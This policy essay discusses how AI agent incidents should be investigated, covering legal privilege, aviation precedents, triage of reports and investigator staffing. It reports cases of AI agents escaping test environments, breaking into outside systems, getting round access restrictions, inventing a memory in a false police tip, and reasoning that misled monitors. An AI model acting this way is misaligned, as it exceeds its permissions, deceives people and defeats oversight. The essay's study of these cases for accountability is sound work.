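Congress can issue subpoenas, and its committee on the 737 MAX obtained records that neither Boeing nor the FAA had published. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that the government should examine systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Much of what he told the senators about the attack came from transcripts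 that OpenAI had chosen to share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for public inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles that the government has authorised. They will not investigate failures of other kinds of AI, such as a coding agent that deletes a database. Their purpose is to understand and reduce the risks, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability. They will be able to demand information and seize evidence. The government has aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary will authorise the vehicles and appoint the inspectors, so the inspectors will need some independence from the officials who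 authorise the vehicles.

Public bodies also have weaknesses. They start with little knowledge of the system, their investigations can take more than a year, and politicians can close them. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major computer attacks. It could not compel evidence, though it severely criticized Microsoft's security in a 2024 report. In January 2025, the government dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

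It would probably be best for the law to require the developer to start investigating at once, and to let a public body take over serious cases with help from evaluators who already know the company. The NTSB similarly uses manufacturers' specialists under its own direction.

### When an explanation becomes evidence

The engineer who approved the agent's last update may best understand why it deleted the appointments. If she writes "we should have caught this in testing", the booking company's lawyer can quote her, but her colleagues may repeat the mistake if she writes nothing.

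AI developers already face this risk. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer-access law. OpenAI says the case has no merit. At the Senate hearing the next day, the chairman, Josh Hawley, said of developers, "if you break it, you pay for it."

Companies often respond by having lawyers run the inquiry. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that what employees tell their company's lawyers for the purpose of legal advice can be privileged, so opponents cannot obtain it. The Court also said that the privilege covers the conversation and not the underlying facts. The booking company could not demand to know what the engineer told the lawyers, but it could question her under oath about what she did. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares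 because it expects a lawsuit.

Privilege can still damage an investigation. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with computer break-ins, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, because a court might order the company to hand over the report. In 2020, for example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its opponents a technical report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit.

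Outside experts likewise assisted OpenAI's lawyers in the company's Hugging Face inquiry. This is normal and doesn't suggest concealment, but it means the fullest account of the organisational cause may be in files that other developers will never read.

### What aviation protects

US aviation law limits the use of an accident investigation's conclusions but keeps most of the facts available. 49 USC 1154(b) bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. NTSB regulations apply this bar to the board's own report, which contains its finding on probable cause, so courts may admit the investigators' factual reports. NTSB staff can testify about what they observed but may not offer an opinion on the cause.

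Some raw evidence gets stronger protection because people would otherwise stop producing it. Under Annex 13, countries must not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for other purposes unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. In American damages cases, a judge can let the parties hear more of a cockpit recording only if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial.

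A different set of rules protects individuals who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send such reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA will generally not penalise an unintentional violation. EU law forbids employers to punish staff for honest errors they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. A similar rule would help the on-call staff at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that the test could continue. They could explain their reasoning without risking their jobs, and OpenAI would still be accountable for the damage.

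The American ban on using investigation reports as evidence does not apply to prosecutors. A rule with the same wording would also not cover the case against OpenAI, because the group suing wants an injunction rather than damages. If Congress copied the provision for AI, it would have to decide whether to extend it to such suits. There is a good argument for allowing the reports in them, since an injunction aims to prevent the next incident.

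### Victims need the same facts

One objection to this protection is that injured people also need to know what happened. If they can't use the best account of the failure, the developer may avoid paying them compensation.

Lawsuits can also reveal causes that companies miss, as one did with GM's ignition switch. A rule denying the victim's lawyer access to the switches or the engineering drawings would have helped keep GM unaware of the cause.

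How much victims lose when the law protects a developer's analysis of its own mistakes depends on the type of liability. That analysis is extremely valuable to them under a negligence rule, but under strict liability the transcript may be enough. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. In those cases the law could protect candid analysis without hurting victims much. Such a rule would not cover lost appointments, so the booking company would still have to prove fault.

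### Dividing the file

A workable division for the veterinary case would look like this.

| Material | Customer and court | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, database log, settings and model version | Full access | Summary |
| The tester's warning and any replies | Full access | Summary |
| Replay results, such as 24 deletions in 200 runs | Full access | Yes |
| What staff told the investigators | Only if a judge finds no other way to hold a fair trial | No |
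| The investigators' view of the cause | May read it, but not use it to claim damages | Yes |
| Later changes to the agent | Not as proof of fault | Yes |

The last row follows an American rule of evidence that stops plaintiffs from using a repair to prove that the earlier product was defective or its maker negligent.

Records from before the inquiry remain open to others, whatever the developer later does with them. Otherwise a company could send the tester's email to its lawyers and call it part of the analysis. The GM litigation divided the material in nearly the same way. In 2015, a federal judge let the company withhold the notes of Valukas's witness interviews, but GM had already handed over his report and agreed to supply the documents it cited.

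Replays are harder to classify as fact or analysis, because the number of deletions is a fact but someone chose which situations to test. A developer that knows the customer's lawyer will see the counts may avoid the most revealing test. The law could require a basic set of replays and let the customer's own expert request others through a secure connection. When an automated search uses software to label millions of transcripts, the transcripts should count as facts and the labels as analysis, because the labels may be wrong.

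Protecting the analysis would reduce a developer's reluctance to look but would not remove it. In the earlier worked example, disclosing a defect cost $12 million, and searching for one led to an expected loss of $1.7 million. Suppose $5 million of that cost comes from opponents quoting the developer's own analysis. With that protected, the expected loss is:

0.2 × (5 − 7) − 0.3 = −$0.7 million

The developer still would not investigate voluntarily. But if the authority detects one in ten failures to investigate, the penalty needed to make the developer investigate falls from just over $17 million to just over $7 million. Protection therefore makes a duty to investigate easier to enforce, but it is a poor substitute for that duty.

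### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers object that a full account would help their competitors. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It also says some safety information would be useful to malicious actors.

Both concerns are legitimate, but neither justifies letting the company alone decide what to remove. An official or a judge could read the full version and settle disputes. American law already lets the NTSB publish a company's trade secret if public health or safety requires it, after giving the company notice and a chance to comment.

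Investigators should handle a description of how an agent escaped its test environment differently. They should send it immediately to anyone who must repair the weakness, and publish it once the repair is done. Security researchers who find holes in software commonly give the maker 90 days to fix them before publishing, so that the details don't stay secret indefinitely.

Outside investigators can also leak confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and increased its spending on security. METR (2026) also describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for unreleased models that only the researchers directly involved may discuss.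 Keeping the evidence on the developer's own equipment, as Anthropic does, reduces the risk further.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers and evaluators must each be able to keep some information from the other. Evaluators need to withhold some test questions, because a model trained on them would pass without being any safer. For the same reason, an investigator might not want to tell the developer which replays it will run next.

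### Too few investigators

The Frontier Model Forum calls the supply of outside assessors "relatively nascent", and critics of the industry agree. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. The two problems are connected because many of the people who can read a training record have worked for a developer or have friends who work for one. The strict rules that apply to auditors would therefore disqualify some of the best candidates.

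A public board of investigators would be easier to fund than to staff. If each investigator cost $500,000 a year with equipment and support, 100 of them would cost $50 million a year, a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest alongside Accenture. A levy on the largest developers could fund the board without letting any of them choose its own investigator. Finding people would take longer, so the board could start with staff on loan from several evaluators, publish their past employers, and exclude anyone who had recently worked for the company under investigation.

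It could also test candidates on failures with a known cause. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed.

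## How deep an investigation each report deserves

Developers will always receive more reports of failures than they can investigate in full. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in a million reported a failure each week, the company would receive 1,200 reports weekly, or about 62,000 a year. A workable duty to investigate has to let developers close most reports within minutes while making it hard for them to close reports that need a fuller investigation.

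### Tens of thousands of episodes

Many failures are discovered without any complaint. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models did things an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These episodes included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitoring.

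The figure comes from unnamed sources. It mixes successful attempts with failed ones, and attempts on the real internet with those in tests where staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused any real-world harm.

Even a low failure rate can produce thousands of failures, because AI developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If a model misbehaved in 2% of 500,000 runs, staff would have 10,000 episodes to examine.

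If a full inquiry takes four people about a month, or 600 hours of work in total, 20,000 inquiries would take 12 million hours. That is a year's work for 7,500 people, about 19 times the staff of the NTSB.

Investigating only confirmed harm would reduce the work but would miss early warnings. When OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using a message board in late May, the agents had not yet seriously harmed anyone outside the company. Victims also may not know they have anything to report. Claude broke into three organisations' systems during security tests, and the two that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the break-ins.

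### Choosing which reports need more work

Sorting reports by how much investigation they need is called triage, as in a hospital emergency department. Six criteria seem most useful for AI failures.

| Criterion | What staff need to establish | Example that calls for more work |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm the event did | A hospital loses patient records |
| Potential severity | How much harm it could easily have done | Only a read-only account stopped a delete command |
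| Novelty | Whether the developer has seen the behaviour before | Agents start leaving messages for one another |
| Recurrence | Whether similar reports exist | Forty customers report deleted databases |
| Concealment | Whether the agent or a member of staff hid or misreported something | An agent reports a backup it never made |
| Doubt about the cause | Whether a test could change the remedy | A colleague's script could also explain the deletion |

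The AI statutes mostly omit potential severity as a criterion. Wei and Heim treat how far a risk has materialised as a separate choice in designing a reporting system, so a law can cover near misses without treating them like disasters.

Adding the criteria into a single score, as the Naranjo scale does for drug reactions, would be a mistake, because a new and well-hidden behaviour that has hurt nobody would score low on severity and recurrence, and staff might close the report. It is safer to give a report more attention if it rates high on any one of the first five criteria.

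The kind of attention a report needs depends on how much doubt remains about the cause. If a developer has already traced nine break-ins to the same open internet connection, the tenth victim still needs a warning and a repair, but another investigation would probably add little.

A developer should take emergency action, such as containing an agent, before deciding how much investigation an event deserves. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) describes an episode on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent found a way out of its test environment. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run.

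### Sorting 10,000 reports

The table shows how a large developer might sort 10,000 reports, about eight weeks' worth at 1,200 a week. All the figures are illustrative.

| Result | Reports | Staff hours per report | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed after a first reading | 8,900 | 0.1 | 890 |
| Followed up | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Tested | 90 | 20 | 1,800 |
| Fully investigated | 10 | 600 | 6,000 |
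| **Total** | **10,000** | | **10,690** |

Most of the closed reports are duplicates, complaints about price or style, or misbehaviour that staff deliberately provoked in a sealed test. Six minutes is enough to read such a report and compare it with known problems. When staff follow up on a report, they read the transcript and ask the customer for missing facts. When they test it, they also replay the interaction with suspected factors removed. In a full investigation, they also examine training and staff decisions, search for similar cases, and may involve outsiders.

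At 1,600 working hours a year, the whole batch takes less than seven staff-years. Full investigations of all 10,000 reports would take 3,750.

Reports should be able to move between groups. The veterinary case would probably start as a follow-up. Once the booking company mentioned that a colleague had run a clean-up script the same afternoon, the developer would need replays to find out whether its agent was prone to such deletions. If staff then found the tester's warning from six weeks before release, the case would deserve a full investigation, because the developer would have to explain why nobody acted on it.

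The ten full investigations take up 56% of the time. Doubling the number of follow-ups would add 2,000 hours, a third of what ten more full investigations would add. A developer worried about missing a warning should therefore start by asking more customers follow-up questions.

The developer should also check the closed reports. Suppose someone who did not do the original sorting picks 300 of them at random and spends two hours on each, which takes as much work as one full investigation. If all 300 were rightly closed, the developer can be fairly confident that it wrongly closed fewer than about 1% of the 8,900, or 89 reports. One of those could still be the first sign of something serious, so an authority might want a larger sample from the categories that worry it most. The authority should also choose the sample, since a developer could pick its easiest cases.

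### England's move away from investigating every serious incident

English hospitals have already worked under a rule that required the same kind of investigation for every serious failure. The 2015 Serious Incident Framework expected National Health Service (NHS) organisations to investigate each incident that met its definition of "serious", normally by root cause analysis and within 60 working days.

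Mosley and Forsyth, two officials who worked on the replacement, wrote that national reviews, patients and staff had shown that organisations struggled to meet these expectations. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website on parliamentary business, the health department said there was evidence that the framework was not improving patient safety enough.

The NHS published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022 to replace its Serious Incident Framework, and planned a 12-month changeover (NHS England, *Serious Incident framework*). NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) asks organisations for "considered and proportionate responses" that draw on a range of methods for examining the whole system of care.

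Each organisation now writes a plan in advance, reviewing its past incidents and the improvements it is already making to decide where more learning would help most. It can choose a full investigation, a review by staff from several professions, or a structured discussion among the people involved. If it already understands why patients keep falling on a ward, it can spend its time preventing falls instead of analysing the next one. Some events still require an investigation, including deaths probably due to problems in care.

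The change also allows more work on some events. The charity Patient Safety Learning points out that hospitals can now learn from incidents that would not have met the old definition of "serious". Article 73 of the EU's AI Act resembles the older English approach because its duty to investigate applies only above a threshold of harm.

The old framework failed, but that doesn't prove the new one makes patients safer. The new framework also gives hospitals more control over which of their own failures they examine. Writing the plan in advance limits that control, because managers have to commit to a plan before they know whom an investigation will embarrass.

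AI developers have stronger commercial reasons than hospitals to avoid awkward cases, so they should have less freedom to decide which cases to investigate fully. A law could require an approved triage plan and a short list of events that always need a full investigation. The list might include any death that an AI system may have caused, any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems, and any sign that an agent or employee concealed a serious failure. A single investigation could cover many cases with the same cause.

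### Why thorough inquiries can end in weak remedies

Even a detailed inquiry may change little. *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event* describes the usual method, in which a team from several professions gathers data and identifies root causes and contributing factors. Safety specialists call the resulting remedies weak if they rely on people's memory, as training and reminders do, and strong if they make the mistake physically difficult.

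Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one American teaching hospital. Only 106 proposed solutions. Training was the most common of the 731 proposed solutions, at 20%, and reinforcing an existing policy made up another 15%. Several types of event happened again despite repeated analyses.

*Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, likewise found that most recommendations were weak and that teams traced a high proportion of root causes to staff behaviour. It attributed these problems to a lack of training in systems thinking, too few experts in how people interact with equipment, and the complicated process for making large organisational changes. Peerally and colleagues, who described the hospital that twice implanted the wrong lens, also criticise the habit of analysing incidents one at a time within a single organisation.

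These studies have limits. Kellogg and colleagues examined one hospital, and researchers who classify a remedy as weak have not measured whether it failed. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* notes that nobody has rigorously studied how effective root cause analysis is. The evidence is still enough to show that an authority should not judge an investigation by its length.

Adding a line to an AI agent's system prompt telling it to be careful with live databases is like putting up a warning poster in a hospital. Removing the agent's permission to delete live records is a stronger remedy. Retraining a model is harder to classify because, unlike a hospital retraining a nurse, a developer can measure the effect by replaying the failure before and after.

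The explanation from Hong Kong probably applies to AI companies too. If an engineer can edit a prompt in an afternoon but needs approval from four teams to change access rights, the company will keep editing prompts. Investigators therefore need to report to someone who can order the harder change.

### Looking back for cases nobody reported

Another company's failure can be a good reason for a developer to review its own past records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic began searching its own security tests two days later.

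The company stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents, and on 27 July the company notified its testing partner and the three organisations affected. Six of the 141,006 runs searched were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would probably have missed all six.

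That review missed the January incident. Anthropic reports that its wider search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is a useful but limited check on the search, because staff already knew what those cases looked like.

Less serious discoveries can also be valuable. When Anthropic ran monitors over other recent tests, it found several faults in how it had set up its test environments. Models had used these faults without compromising any outside system. These were near misses, and the company could correct the faults before they did damage.

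#### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published the results of a wider look at its models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
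- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a browsing tool.

Grouping cases with a similar mechanism saves work because one inquiry can cover many of them. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and used the form to offer information about a killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

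The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

The tip did almost no harm, so a rule based on confirmed harm would have excluded it, but detectives could have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. The gap in the instructions explains part of the failure, but not why the model invented a memory. Under the six criteria, the tip would deserve replays but probably not a full investigation of its own.

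Anthropic began its July review five days after the tip, but the review covered security tests. Haiku was doing ordinary web tasks, so the review did not include its transcript. A review that searches only the setting of the first incident can miss the same behaviour elsewhere. Reviews should also search for the behaviour itself, in this case taking unauthorised actions on real systems.

The 81 days include both slow detection and slow notification, which have different remedies. Faster detection requires better monitoring, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident its monitoring works. Faster notification requires only a rule that the developer must tell anyone affected as soon as it identifies them, even if its inquiry has hardly begun. In July, Anthropic did this within three days.

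Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world impact minimal. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement without knowing whom to ask, so an authority should receive the names in confidence.

### When an inquiry may close

A developer should be able to close an inquiry in any of three ways. It can show the cause by changing the suspected factor and replaying the case enough times to establish that the failure rate changes. It can show that a remedy works, even if the cause remains uncertain. Or it can state that the cause is unknown and describe how it investigated.

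To show that a remedy works, a developer must test it against the original failure and variations of it. Anthropic tested several safeguards this way after its security incidents. The cyberattack filters in its product Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents, and the automatic checks in its coding tool would have stopped two of them. New monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident because that reasoning was misleading. Anthropic would not have found this weakness in the monitors if it had tested only the filters.

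Anthropic's search for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 is a good example of how to report an unresolved cause honestly. The company found no single root cause, but it published enough of its results for readers to judge what it has ruled out and what it still has to explain.

A statement that the cause is unknown should therefore list the tests and their results, the missing evidence, and the measures protecting users in the meantime. In the veterinary case, the developer might report that the database log no longer exists, that the agent deleted the records in 24 of 200 replays, and that the agent can no longer delete live data without a person's approval. A developer that reports "We could not reproduce the problem" should also give the number of attempts and the conditions.

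Some common reasons for closing a case are inadequate. A developer should not close a case merely because it has replaced the model, since similar training may have produced the same fault in the new one. GM cited the cost of a repair when it closed its first ignition inquiry, but that cost does not explain what went wrong. If a customer stops replying, the developer can stop following up once it has recorded its attempts, but it should still examine its own records.

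A developer can also reasonably examine some incidents more closely than others within one inquiry. When British testers reported unauthorised actions in nine runs, Anthropic analysed one transcript in detail and described the other eight separately. It gave the January incident only a preliminary assessment at first, partly because the incident involved an early version of an older model with different training. Such choices are easier to accept when the developer explains them.

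Every closed case should include conditions for reopening it, such as three more complaints about the same behaviour. Anthropic revised its explanation of the July incidents after six weeks. A rule that made the first account final would have discouraged that correction.

### The burden on small developers and safety staff

With proportionate triage, a duty to investigate would create only modest routine work, even for small developers. If a twelve-person company received 40 reports a year, closed 36, followed up three and tested one, it would spend about 30 hours a year on them at the rates in the table.

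A full investigation is a more serious burden. At six hundred hours, it would take more than a third of one employee's working year, and the company may have no one who knows how to do it. The company may also have built its agent on another company's model, whose weights and training records it cannot examine.

Exempting small companies completely would leave a large gap, because a two-person company can sell an agent that deletes a hospital's records. A better rule would require every developer to preserve evidence and ask basic questions, but let small ones share an investigator or pass the technical work to the model's developer, which would need a duty to help.

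A stronger objection is that investigations would take staff away from other safety work. At 1,200 reports a week, the illustrative developer would need about 42 full-time staff. At $500,000 each, they would cost about $21 million a year, which a leading developer can afford. Finding 42 people with the right skills is harder, and many of them would otherwise be testing the next model before its release. A law that required a full investigation of every minor failure could therefore make AI less safe.

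However, staff who investigate one failure may also be doing some of the work needed to prevent the next. Anthropic admits that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents. It has since added tests based on what it learned, including a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution.

The overlap is smallest for mild, familiar failures with a known remedy, and developers should be free to close those quickly. An authority could adjust the balance each year by reviewing the sample of closed reports. It could require more follow-ups if the sample contained many missed warnings. If full investigations kept leading developers to add another line to the system prompt, the authority could require fewer investigations and insist on stronger repairs.
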